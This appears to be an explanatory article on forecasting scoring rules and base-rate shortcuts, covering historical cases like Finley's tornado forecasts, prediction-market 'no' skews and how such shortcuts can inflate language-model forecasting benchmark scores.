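# Scoring well without judgment: shortcut strategies in forecasting tournaments, benchmarks and training

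## What does a forecasting score measure, and what counts as a shortcut?

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people or computer programs assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Forecasting benchmarks do the same for AI systems, mostly large language models, and some developers now also train models on the scores. The scores are used to measure judgment, meaning how well a forecaster understands the events, but they measure it imperfectly. If nine in ten questions turn out "no", a forecaster who answers "no" to every question is right 90% of the time without reading any of them. How well this strategy scores depends on the scoring rule.

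A usable question needs a title, a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for what counts as "yes". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example title "Will the US government resume collecting student loan payments in 2025?" A tournament would add a deadline of 31 December 2025 and criteria. These might count the answer as "yes" if the Department of Education's website shows that borrowers have received bills for a payment due in 2025, even if a court later suspends the bills. Someone else could write criteria that count the answer as "no" if the bills are suspended. After the deadline, an official applies the criteria and announces the resolution, usually "yes" or "no", and the forecasts are scored.

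Here p is the forecast probability of "yes", and y is the outcome, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The Brier score is the squared difference (p − y)², averaged over questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no". The log score is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Higher is better and zero is perfect. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores −0.22 or −1.61. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity on that question, and their average is then minus infinity too, however well they do on other questions. Accuracy, a cruder measure, turns every probability of 0.5 or more into "yes" and the rest into "no", then counts the share of correct answers, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 score the same.

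Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score passes the stricter test, and the proof takes one line. If she believes q and reports p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

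Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The log score is strictly proper too. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because someone who believes 0.3 can report 0 without lowering her expected score. The absolute difference between p and y is not proper at all, though it looks as reasonable as the Brier score. With a belief of 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest report but only 0.30 for a report of 0.

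When Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters had to choose between ignoring the verification system and "playing the system", since working out what the system rewarded was often easier than working out the weather. By the end of the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper scoring rules had become a principled method used in meteorology, economics and psychology.

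A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport a belief, however the forecaster arrived at it. A forecaster who knows nothing about student loans, but knows that 20% of the questions in a set resolve "yes", can honestly report 0.2 on a student loan question and get the same score as someone who reached 0.2 by studying the subject. The rule also works this way only for forecasters who are trying to maximize their expected score. Paleka and colleagues point out that a prize for first place can give contestants a reason to gamble on exaggerated probabilities.

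### What a constant forecast earns

Let b be the base rate, the share of questions in the set that resolve "yes". A constant forecast c, the same number for every question, has an average Brier score of

(c − b)² + b(1 − b).

This is the formula for honest reporting with b in place of the belief, so the best constant forecast is b itself, which scores b(1 − b). Always forecasting 0 scores b, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25 on any set of questions. Always forecasting 0 therefore beats always forecasting 0.5 only when b is below 0.25.

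| Base rate b | Brier, always 0 | Brier, always 0.5 | Brier, always b | Accuracy, always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 95% |

Always forecasting 0 gives a Brier score only b² worse than always forecasting the base rate b, which is the best constant forecast. That gap is tiny when "yes" is rare (0.0025 at a base rate of 5%). The log score penalizes false certainty far more heavily, because a single "yes" gives a forecaster who always says 0 an infinite penalty. A constant forecast of 1% beats a constant 50% on the log score only when b is below about 15%, compared with about 25.5% on the Brier score.

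Brier worked out the best constant forecast for ten occasions on which real rain forecasts had been made. It rained on three of them. He summed the squared errors over both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so the figures here are half his, to match the modern scale. The actual forecasts score 0.095, a constant 0.3 scores 0.21, and a constant 0.2 scores 0.22. Missing the base rate by 0.1 therefore worsens the score by (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01. Brier added that a forecaster does not know the frequency in advance and would have to estimate it from climate records. Tournament forecasters also have to estimate the base rate, but a rough guess is easy because most real question sets contain more "no" than "yes" answers.

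A raw Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and says 0.5 to the rest scores 0.125. Another forecaster uses the base rate for every rare event but cuts the error on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, and wins with a score of about 0.10. Perfect foresight can lower the score on the rare-event questions by only 0.0475 on average, because forecasting 5% every time already scores 0.0475.

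### Taking the score apart

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k has n_k questions, a stated probability p_k, and a share o_k that resolved "yes". With N questions in all,

Brier = (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies. The subtracted term is discrimination, the extent to which the forecaster gave different probabilities to questions that came out differently. (Murphy called it "resolution", which can be confused with the resolution of a question.) The remaining term, b(1 − b), is uncertainty. It depends only on the question set and equals the score of the best constant forecast.

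A forecaster answers ten questions, of which three resolve "yes", as in Brier's rain example. She gives five of them a probability of 0.1, and none resolves "yes". She gives the other five 0.7, and three resolve "yes". Adding up the squared errors directly gives 5 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.30, or 0.13 per question.

Murphy's decomposition groups her forecasts by probability. The events she forecast at 0.1 had an observed frequency of 0, and those she forecast at 0.7 had an observed frequency of 0.6. Each forecast differs from the observed frequency by 0.1, so calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Each observed frequency differs from the base rate of 0.3 by 0.3, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so her score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.13.

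| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier | Accuracy | Skill against constant 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.7, as above | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 80% | 0.38 |
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 70% | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 30% | −0.19 |
| Always 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 | 70% | −0.43 |

A constant forecast has no discrimination, because it puts every question in one group. But a constant forecast at the base rate has perfect calibration, so calibration alone is a poor guide to judgment. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about each. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. An informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her front-runners won and she had said one in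 ten, but her Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

A statistician can also correct calibration afterwards. If the forecaster in the ten-question example had said 0 instead of 0.1 and 0.6 instead of 0.7, she would have scored 0.12 rather than 0.13. Such a correction cannot add discrimination, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* builds the whole decomposition from comparisons with the corrected score. Calibration error is the actual score minus the corrected score (0.13 − 0.12), and discrimination is the constant forecast's score minus the corrected score (0.21 − 0.12).

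The last column of the table is a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the possible improvement. For the Brier score, it is 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score). A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who ties the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. The same forecaster's skill score changes with the reference. The forecaster with a Brier score of 0.13 has a skill score of 0.38 against the constant 0.3, 0.48 against the constant 0.5, and 0.57 against always saying 0. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They credit Murphy with showing that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

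How skilled an AI system appears depends on the reference forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. The models saw only the question and could not search the web. On the later half of the questions (1,502 of them), four Claude models, made by Anthropic and since superseded, had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Compared with the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 0.5, that is a skill of 23% to 27%. But a constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216 on those questions, and measured against that, the models' skill was only 11% to 15%. A small Qwen model, from another developer, scored 0.234, worse than the base-rate forecast. This comparison slightly understates the models' skill, because Li and colleagues calculated the base rate from the outcomes and a live forecaster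 would have to guess it, but it is still much more accurate than a comparison with 0.5.

A positive skill score or a large discrimination term rules out a constant forecast as the explanation, but it doesn't establish judgment. In the ten-question example, the forecaster would get the same score whether she said 0.7 to five questions because she knew the subject or because those five had wording that tends to go with "yes".

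### Finley's tornadoes

The trouble with crediting a forecaster for saying "no" came to light early. In the spring of 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He did so twice a day, mostly for periods of eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, his history of the episode, pools the results:

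| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley counted the correct forecasts of both kinds together and got 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert remarked that one could match or beat Finley "without any study of the meteorological record" (transcribed in Halbert, 2021, *Library Series*). He thought it was a fallacy to treat forecasting a rare event and forecasting its absence as equally difficult. He added that he did not undervalue Finley's results and found them encouraging.

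He was right on both counts. Finley scored worse than the shortcut of always saying "no" because he tried to forecast tornadoes. Of his 100 warnings, 28 were right and 72 were wrong, so he got 44 fewer forecasts right than the shortcut would have. Yet a tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his all-clears, so his forecasts discriminated well for an event with a base rate of 1.8%. Under accuracy scoring, a warning with less than an even chance of coming true lowers the forecaster's expected score, however useful it may be to people in the district.

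Gilbert's remedy was to subtract the hits expected by luck. A forecaster who issued 100 warnings at random would have hit about 1.8 of the 51 tornadoes (100 × 51 ÷ 2,803). Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from both Finley's 28 hits and the 123 cases in which a tornado was forecast or occurred, or both, then divided the first result by the second, which gives (28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) = 0.216. Within months, the philosopher Charles S. Peirce proposed subtracting the share of quiet periods in which Finley raised a false alarm from the share of tornadoes he caught, which gives 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Never forecasting a tornado earns zero on either measure. A later measure, in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by Australian weather researchers, puts Finley 36% above random chance. The three figures measure different things, so averaging them would not be useful, but on all three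 Finley scores higher than a forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

He would also have scored better by giving probabilities. Read as probabilities of 0% or 100%, his forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.018 for always saying 0%. If he had instead said 28% where he forecast a tornado and 0.9% elsewhere, his score would have been about 0.0153, against 0.0179 for the best constant, a skill of 14%. Those two percentages are taken from the outcomes, so this slightly overstates his skill. Murphy dates the first substantive discussions of forecast verification to this affair and notes that later meteorologists reinvented several of the 1880s measures under new names.

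### What makes a strategy a shortcut

A shortcut is a strategy that improves the score by exploiting regularities in the question set or the scoring procedure, and that would fail if those regularities changed. The test is to change the questions while keeping the underlying events the same. For example, if a set has a base rate of 0.2, every question can be turned into its opposite, so that "Will the bill pass by June?" becomes "Will the bill fail to pass by June?" A forecaster who has thought about the bill replaces p with 1 − p and keeps the same Brier score. A forecaster who always says 0 goes from 0.20 to 0.80, and one who always says 0.2 goes from 0.16 to 0.52.

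Reversing the question doesn't expose every shortcut. Someone who always bets that the bill won't pass, however the question is worded, scores the same after the reversal but would fail on a set with more bills that passed. The evaluator therefore has to identify which regularity a strategy depends on and vary that one. Calling a strategy a shortcut doesn't imply cheating. A proper scoring rule encourages a forecaster who knows only the base rate to report it, and the mistake is to read the resulting score as evidence of insight.

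The term "base rate" is confusing because it has two meanings. It can mean the share of "yes" answers in a question set, which depends on the choices of the people who wrote and selected the questions. It can also mean the share of past cases of some kind that came out "yes". This second kind is a sound basis for a forecast because it is a fact about the world and stays useful when someone else writes the questions. Brier thought that a forecaster who foresaw an unusually wet spell deserved credit even if he could not tell one day from another. That credit is fair because he knew something about the weather. A forecaster who knows that a website's questions mostly resolve "no" has learned about the website instead. Even a sound base rate has to fit the case. Hazen, one of Finley's critics, made this point in 1887 when he separated the chance of a tornado on any day of the year from the chance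 on the 50 or so days when tornadoes are very likely.

Leakage is a different problem, in which information about the outcome reaches the forecaster through training data, search results or the question text. It arises mainly in backtests, where a forecaster answers questions that have already resolved but is supposed to know only what came before the outcome. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to dates before October of that year. One page was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Rewording the question can't expose this kind of leak, because a forecaster who has read the page knows the answer under any wording. Only testing on questions whose outcome nobody knows yet can expose it.

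Li and colleagues' results show how easily leakage can occur. They treat questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as beyond the Claude models' training data, but their table gives three of the four models later training cutoffs, one of them January 2026. The model with the earliest cutoff, March 2025, had the best score, so leakage probably does not explain the models' lead over the base rate. Leakage and shortcuts overlap in the question text, where a clue to the answer may be both a leak and something a shortcut can exploit.

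Four kinds of shortcut recur in forecasting. The first is leaning towards "no", which scores well as long as most questions resolve "no". The second is forecasting that the status quo will continue. This can be sound judgment, but it becomes a shortcut when it succeeds because the question set has few questions where something changed. The third is using question artifacts, which are features of a question's selection or wording that reveal the answer even to a forecaster who knows nothing about the event. The fourth is exploiting resolution criteria, where the forecaster relies on a difference between the apparent meaning of a question's title and what counts under its written rules.

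## Why do so many questions resolve "no", and how much is leaning "no" worth?

Leaning towards "no" improves a forecaster's score only if most questions resolve "no". Most do on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a betting exchange regulated in the United States. Part of the reason is that questions need deadlines. Without one, a question could never resolve "no", because someone could always argue that the event might still happen. Questions also need a condition that an official can check, and Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, suggest that specific conditions are less likely to come true. Suppose a government has a 70% chance of ever resuming the collection of student loan payments. If it does, it has a 70% chance of doing so before the deadline, and then a 90% chance of doing so in a way that meets the resolution criteria. The question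 has only about a 44% chance of resolving "yes", even though the government will probably resume collection eventually.

People also like to ask about dramatic events, most of which don't happen. In 2025, according to Blockworks' *Why investors should say 'no' more often*, Polymarket's customers bet on whether Canada would become the 51st US state by the end of the year and whether Jesus would return before the release of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. A question about whether Canada would stay independent would have resolved "yes", but writers usually ask whether something will change, so "no" means the status quo continues.

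The skew toward "no" grows when a platform splits one question into many. An election with 30 candidates becomes 30 yes/no questions, and 29 of them resolve "no". *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses*, an anonymous analysis with data up to February 2026, counts 93,876 such contracts from 13,160 original questions, about seven per question. If exactly one contract in each group paid out, only 14% of them resolved "yes". As with the 100 cardinals in the papal conclave, a forecaster can get a very good Brier score (0.032 for 30 candidates) by giving every candidate an equal chance, which requires knowing only how many candidates there are.

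Some Polymarket headings group questions that can all resolve "yes", unlike questions about which candidate will win an election. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) counted 614,883 traded questions under 255,427 headings. The average heading has 2.4 questions and the largest has 144, but the median has one.

### How large the skew is

The most quoted figure is that 73% of Polymarket questions resolve "no". Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, put it at 73.4% when he released a trading bot in April 2026. According to Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*, Polymarket's own accuracy page gives 73.3% across all resolved markets. A copy of that page, *How accurate is Polymarket?*, credits the data to dashboards by the analyst Alex McCullough. The count includes questions split into a separate market for each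 candidate, so every losing candidate adds a "no".

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a milder skew. Up to the end of 2025, 40.4% of Polymarket questions about sports, cryptocurrency and politics resolved "yes". These subjects make up 57% of the Polymarket questions in Le's data, and most of the rest are one-off questions on topics such as celebrities and product launches. If the two counts covered the same questions, the remaining 43% would have to resolve "yes" only about 8% of the time. That seems too low, so the counts probably differ in other ways too.

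Pratt and colleagues give figures for GleanGen, an internal prediction market at Google. In the table, the share of "yes" answers comes from these sources, and the other two columns are calculated from it.

| Question set | Resolved "yes" | Brier, best constant | Gain over always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, all (platform's count) | 26.7% | 0.196 | 0.054 |
| Polymarket, politics (Le) | 30.7% | 0.213 | 0.037 |
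| Polymarket, sports (Le) | 35.3% | 0.228 | 0.022 |
| Polymarket, cryptocurrency (Le) | 44.3% | 0.247 | 0.003 |
| Kalshi, all (Le) | 38.1% | 0.236 | 0.014 |
| Kalshi, politics (Le) | 40.2% | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| Kalshi, weather (Le) | 24.0% | 0.182 | 0.068 |
| GleanGen, first set of 351 (Pratt and colleagues) | 39.9% | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| GleanGen, second set of 341 (Pratt and colleagues) | 34.6% | 0.226 | 0.024 |

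The last column shows how much a forecaster who knows nothing about the events gains by leaning "no" instead of saying 50% to everything. The gain is (0.5 − b)², where b is the base rate, so it shrinks quickly as b approaches one half. It is nearly five times as large on Kalshi's weather questions as on Kalshi as a whole. Leaning too far can wipe out the gain. Saying 0% to every Polymarket question scores 0.267, slightly worse than saying 50% to every question.

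Splitting explains some of the differences between subjects. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, cryptocurrency headings average 1.2 questions and political headings average 4.1, which fits the lower share of "yes" answers in politics. But sports headings average 5.0 questions, and sports questions resolve "yes" more often than political ones, so the number of questions under a heading can't be the only cause.

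### A language model that leaned low

A skewed question set can make a poor forecaster look good, and Pratt and colleagues concluded that this had happened in their experiment. They tested PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, against GleanGen, a play-money prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees have traded. They removed questions about Google's internal affairs and set the forecast date at 1 August 2022, just after the model's training data ended. Their main set had 78 questions open on that date. For each one, they used the market's price that day as the human forecast and the average of eight answers from the model as the model's forecast.

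The plain prompt, which described the event and asked for a probability, got a Brier score of 0.1221, better than the market's 0.1334. Every prompt that told the model to copy the methods of good human forecasters did worse than the plain prompt. Pratt and colleagues suspected that the plain prompt did well because it produced low probabilities and most of the events hadn't happened. To correct for this, they averaged the Brier score for events that happened with the Brier score for events that didn't. The market scored better on this weighted measure, with 0.1746 to the plain prompt's 0.1955.

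| Forecaster | Brier | Events that happened | Events that did not | Weighted Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GleanGen market | 0.1334 | 0.2592 | 0.0901 | 0.1746 |
| Plain prompt | 0.1221 | 0.3407 | 0.0503 | 0.1955 |
| "You are a superforecaster" | 0.1483 | 0.3334 | 0.0860 | 0.2097 |
| Break the event into steps | 0.1895 | 0.2378 | 0.1728 | 0.2053 |
| Start from a base rate | 0.1562 | 0.4545 | 0.0534 | 0.2540 |
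| Argue both sides | 0.1553 | 0.3406 | 0.0914 | 0.2159 |
| Average several invented experts | 0.1706 | 0.2176 | 0.1544 | 0.1860 |
| Read news headlines | 0.1235 | 0.3353 | 0.0546 | 0.1950 |
| Always 26% (calculated) | 0.191 | 0.553 | 0.066 | 0.309 |

In one of two further tests, Pratt and colleagues had the model answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasons. Its probabilities were consistently higher when it wrote out its reasons first. The researchers took this to mean that the elaborate prompts scored worse because they raised the probabilities, not because they made the model a worse forecaster.

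In the other test they reversed each event, so that "Candidate A becomes president" became "Candidate A does not become president", and subtracted the model's answer from 1 to get its implied probability for the original event. PaLM 2 gave the original events an average probability of 0.2529, but its answers to the reversed questions implied 0.3965. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to about 0.86 on average, instead of 1.

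So PaLM 2 did lean low. Pratt and colleagues say this is the likely reason for its success, but their figures only partly support that. The calculations in the next four paragraphs are based on the published scores, but Pratt and colleagues do not report them.

Most rows of the table are consistent with 20 "yes" answers among the 78 questions, a base rate of 26%. That is well below the full set's 40%, perhaps because some events had already happened by August and their questions had closed. A constant forecast of 26% would have scored 0.191. Against that forecast, the plain prompt has a skill of 36% and the market 30%. If the model had only leaned low, it would have scored like the last row of the table, but it beat that row both on events that happened and on events that didn't.

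The scores also imply that, with the plain prompt, the model gave higher probabilities on average to events that happened than to events that didn't. Its mean squared error on the events that happened was 0.3407. The average error can't be larger than the square root of that, 0.58, so the model gave these events an average probability of at least 42%. Its average over all the events was 25%, so its average for the others was no more than about 20%.

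Any Brier score contains the term (m − b)², where m is the forecaster's average probability and b is the base rate, so we can estimate how much the lean is worth. The market's average was 0.328 and the base rate was 0.256, which added 0.005 to the market's score. The model's average was almost exactly right, so the term added almost nothing to its score. The lean therefore accounts for 0.005 of the model's 0.011 lead over the market, a little under half. With only 78 questions, the whole lead could be luck, although the plain prompt also beat the market on the second set of questions, scoring 0.1062 to the market's 0.1413.

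PaLM 2's average probability for these events across the original and reversed wordings is 0.325, almost the same as the market's 0.328. So without the effect of the wording, it would have overestimated these events about as much as the Google employees did, and its lean toward "no" happened to cancel the mistake. But its Brier score was much worse on the reversed questions, at 0.1814, and the higher average probability accounts for only a third of the increase. The model must also have made worse forecasts question by question, perhaps because it handled negative sentences badly. Higher probabilities also explain only some of the results from elaborate prompts. Breaking events into steps improved the score on events that happened and worsened it on the rest, as higher probabilities would, but starting from a base rate made both scores worse.

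PaLM 2's lean toward "no" is a poor guide to the models of 2025 and 2026. The lean depended on the prompt, and asking for reasons first raised the model's probabilities. Many current models reason before they answer. The Claude models that Li, Li and Cong tested in 2026 beat the best constant forecast, so leaning "no" can't fully explain their scores, but a Brier score alone doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are too low or too high. To find out, an evaluator has to compare the model's average probability with the base rate, or reverse the questions.

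### Why equal weighting misleads

The weighted Brier score removes the reward for always saying "no". A forecaster who says 0% to everything scores 0.5, and no constant forecast can do better than 0.25. But it isn't a proper scoring rule, so it also penalizes honest forecasts.

Take a large question set with a base rate of 25%. Giving the two outcomes equal weight makes each "yes" question count twice as much as it does in the ordinary average, and each "no" question two thirds as much. For an event with a true probability of 25%, a forecaster who reports p can expect a penalty of

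0.25 × 2 × (1 − p)² + 0.75 × ⅔ × p² = 0.5(1 − p)² + 0.5p².

An honest report of 25% gives 0.3125. Reporting 50% gives 0.25, which is the minimum. More generally, if the true probability is q and the base rate is b, the best report is

p = q(1 − b) / [q(1 − b) + (1 − q)b].

This multiplies the odds of the event by (1 − b)/b, which is 3 when the base rate is 25%. At that base rate, a forecaster scored this way should report 25% for an event they believe is 10% likely, and 75% for one they believe is 50% likely. The weighted score rewards reporting how likely each event would be in a set where half the events happened. Nobody had asked the model or the Google employees for that probability. The market's higher average probability hurt its ordinary score but helped its weighted one, so its win on the weighted score can't show that its traders understood the events better. The prompt with invented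 experts benefited in the same way, moving from second-worst on the ordinary score to best on the weighted one.

The problem is a mild case of the one *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) describes. The public tends to examine forecasts only after a disaster, especially one that forecasters missed. If only those forecasts count, Lerch and colleagues observe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". A forecaster who gives every possible disaster a 100% chance gets a perfect Brier score on the disasters that occur, however many false alarms they raise.

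The same selection makes an honest forecaster look complacent. If she gives 25% to each of 100 events and 25 of them happen, her calibration is perfect, but anyone who looks only at those 25 will see that she thought each one unlikely. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) extends the warning to any evaluation that sorts forecasts by outcome, even if it keeps both groups. This includes the table of PaLM 2's scores, where Pratt and colleagues treat the large gap between the two outcome columns as a sign of bias. A constant forecast at the true base rate produces an even larger gap, scoring 0.553 in one column and 0.066 in the other.

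### Why a good score need not make a profit

Crispin released a bot called Nothing Ever Happens that buys only "no" contracts, and only on non-sports questions. "Why predict the future when 73.4% of all Polymarkets resolve as No?" he wrote. Using that base rate as the forecast for every question improves the Brier score by 0.054 compared with always saying 50%. In a market, it may earn nothing, because the bot has to pay the current price and other traders can know the base rate too.

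A "no" contract pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen. If the "yes" price is m, "no" costs about 1 − m, and the buyer's profit is m − y, where y is again the outcome, 1 or 0. Buying one "no" contract on every question therefore earns, on average, the mean "yes" price minus the base rate per contract. The profit depends on how overpriced "yes" is, so with a base rate of 27%, the strategy earns nothing if the average "yes" price is also 27 cents.

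On GleanGen, the average price on 1 August 2022 was about 33 cents and 26% of the events happened, so the strategy would have made roughly 7 cents of play money per contract. With 78 questions, the standard error is about 4 cents even if the events were independent, so this is weak evidence that the market was wrong.

Split questions show the difference between score and profit most clearly. Someone who buys "no" on all 30 candidates in an election wins 29 of the 30 bets. Her profit is the sum of the 30 "yes" prices minus one dollar, so if the prices add up to a dollar, she makes nothing.

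After his announcement went viral, Crispin explained that the bot needed to pay less than 73 cents per contract in the long run, and that he had set a ceiling of 65 cents and looked for new markets closer to 50. A contract that pays off 73.3% of the time is worth 73.3 cents, so buying at 75 cents wouldn't cover the losing bets, although Protos says it "barely" would.

The price ceiling also limits the bot to questions that other traders consider unusually likely to resolve "yes", so the 73% rate of "no" across all questions doesn't apply to the contracts it buys. Suppose half the questions have a 97% chance of resolving "no", the other half have a 50% chance, and prices match those chances. Overall, 73.5% resolve "no", but contracts on the first half cost too much for the bot. It buys only contracts on the second half, for 50 cents each. Those pay off half the time, so it breaks even before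 fees.

Nobody has shown that the bot makes money. Protos calls it a money-losing bot in its headline but gives no profit or loss figure, only a screenshot of a $2,859 portfolio that was mostly for demonstration. Crispin told followers not to expect profits. Blockworks mentions, without citing a source, a Polymarket customer who made about $2.1 million betting "no" on nearly everything. One winner among more than two million accounts doesn't establish that the strategy works.

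Larger studies do find that bettors overpay for "yes" on Kalshi. Becker, in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, analysed 72.1 million trades there and found that buying "yes" for 1 cent lost 41% on average, while buying "no" for 1 cent gained 23%. Overpaying for unlikely outcomes (the favourite–longshot bias) can't explain this difference, since both contracts cost the same. But a trader who takes the other side of the 1-cent "yes" bet, by buying "no" at 99 cents, still gains only about 0.41 cents on average, or 0.4% of the stake.

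*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) examines Kalshi questions about a single person or company, such as whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the Super Bowl. Traders who accepted an existing offer bought "yes" 60% of the time, although only 31% of the trades were in markets that resolved "yes". These "yes" contracts cost too much at every price level. The traders who had posted the offers earned 1.91 cents per contract before fees, compared with 0.82 cents on questions about stock indices, interest rates and other broad measures. Much of their profit came from selling "yes" to optimists, but they took both sides of the market, so their earnings don't show the return on always buying "no".

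Even on Kalshi, a trader who bought every "no" would do well in some subjects and badly in others. When "yes" cost 75 cents, Le estimates that the event happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. Buying "no" at about 25 cents would therefore have lost more than half the purchase price on average in politics and gained about a quarter in weather.

The evidence from Polymarket is more mixed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted 561 million purchases by price, without separating "yes" from "no". Contracts costing 90 cents or more, which include the safest "no" bets, returned between 0.3% and 0.8% before fees. Contracts under 10 cents lost 6.3% when every question had equal weight, but gained 4.1% when every heading (a group of questions) had equal weight. The loss comes from headings with many questions, which count many times in the first average and once in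 the second. Weighting every question equally can therefore make betting against unlikely outcomes look more reliable than it is.

The anonymous Polymarket analysis separates the two kinds of question. In split questions with a "yes" price of 40 to 50 cents, "yes" won 39% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than the prices implied. In standalone questions at the same prices, it won 48% of the time, about 3 points more than they implied, though that difference could be chance because there were only 500 such questions. These figures use prices from the day before resolution. Crispin's bot looks for "no" contracts between about 50 and 65 cents ("yes" prices between about 35 and 50). If the standalone figures also hold for new markets, buying "no" on standalone questions in that range would lose between one and three cents per contract before fees.

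## When is predicting no change a shortcut, and when is it good judgment?

Crispin named his betting bot Nothing Ever Happens, but betting "no" means betting on no change only when the question asks whether something will change. For "Will the minister resign by June?", the status quo answer is "no". For "Will the swimmer still hold the world record in June?", it is "yes", and a bot that bought "no" would be betting that someone breaks the record. Someone who always predicts the status quo still has to read each question closely enough to see which answer means no change.

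Both kinds of question appear in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI systems with human forecasters. Many of its questions come from templates, which Paleka and colleagues list. Of two templates about chess players, one is whether a player's world ranking will be at least as high as it is now, and the other is whether the player's rating will be at least 1% higher. If neither number changes, the first question resolves "yes" and the second "no".

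The forecaster also has to decide what stays the same. If unemployment has risen every month for a year, "no change" could mean that it stays at today's rate or that it keeps rising. Those forecasts lead to opposite answers to a question about whether unemployment will be higher in December.

### How hard simple rules are to beat

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared simple rules of this kind with forecasts he had collected over many years from 284 experts who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible outcomes: things would stay about the same, or move in one direction or the other. Some rules gave each outcome a probability equal to its past frequency, and others predicted that a country's recent trend would continue. Tetlock found no subject on which the experts clearly beat the rules.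 He estimated that the best human forecasters could predict about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 25% to 30% for the rules that extended recent trends and 47% for more sophisticated statistical models.

A rule that extends the present trend misses every turning point. It can still outscore experts on average if turning points are rare and the experts who try to predict them raise many false alarms, as Finley did with tornadoes. Tetlock's result is good evidence that his experts should have given more weight to continuity, but no one could have used the rules to predict when continuity would end.

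ViEWS, an early-warning project based at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, held a competition to predict changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. One of the competition's scores, TADDA, took the absolute error and added a penalty for getting the direction of change wrong. A model that always predicted zero change beat every submitted model on that score, according to *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher and colleagues, 2023).

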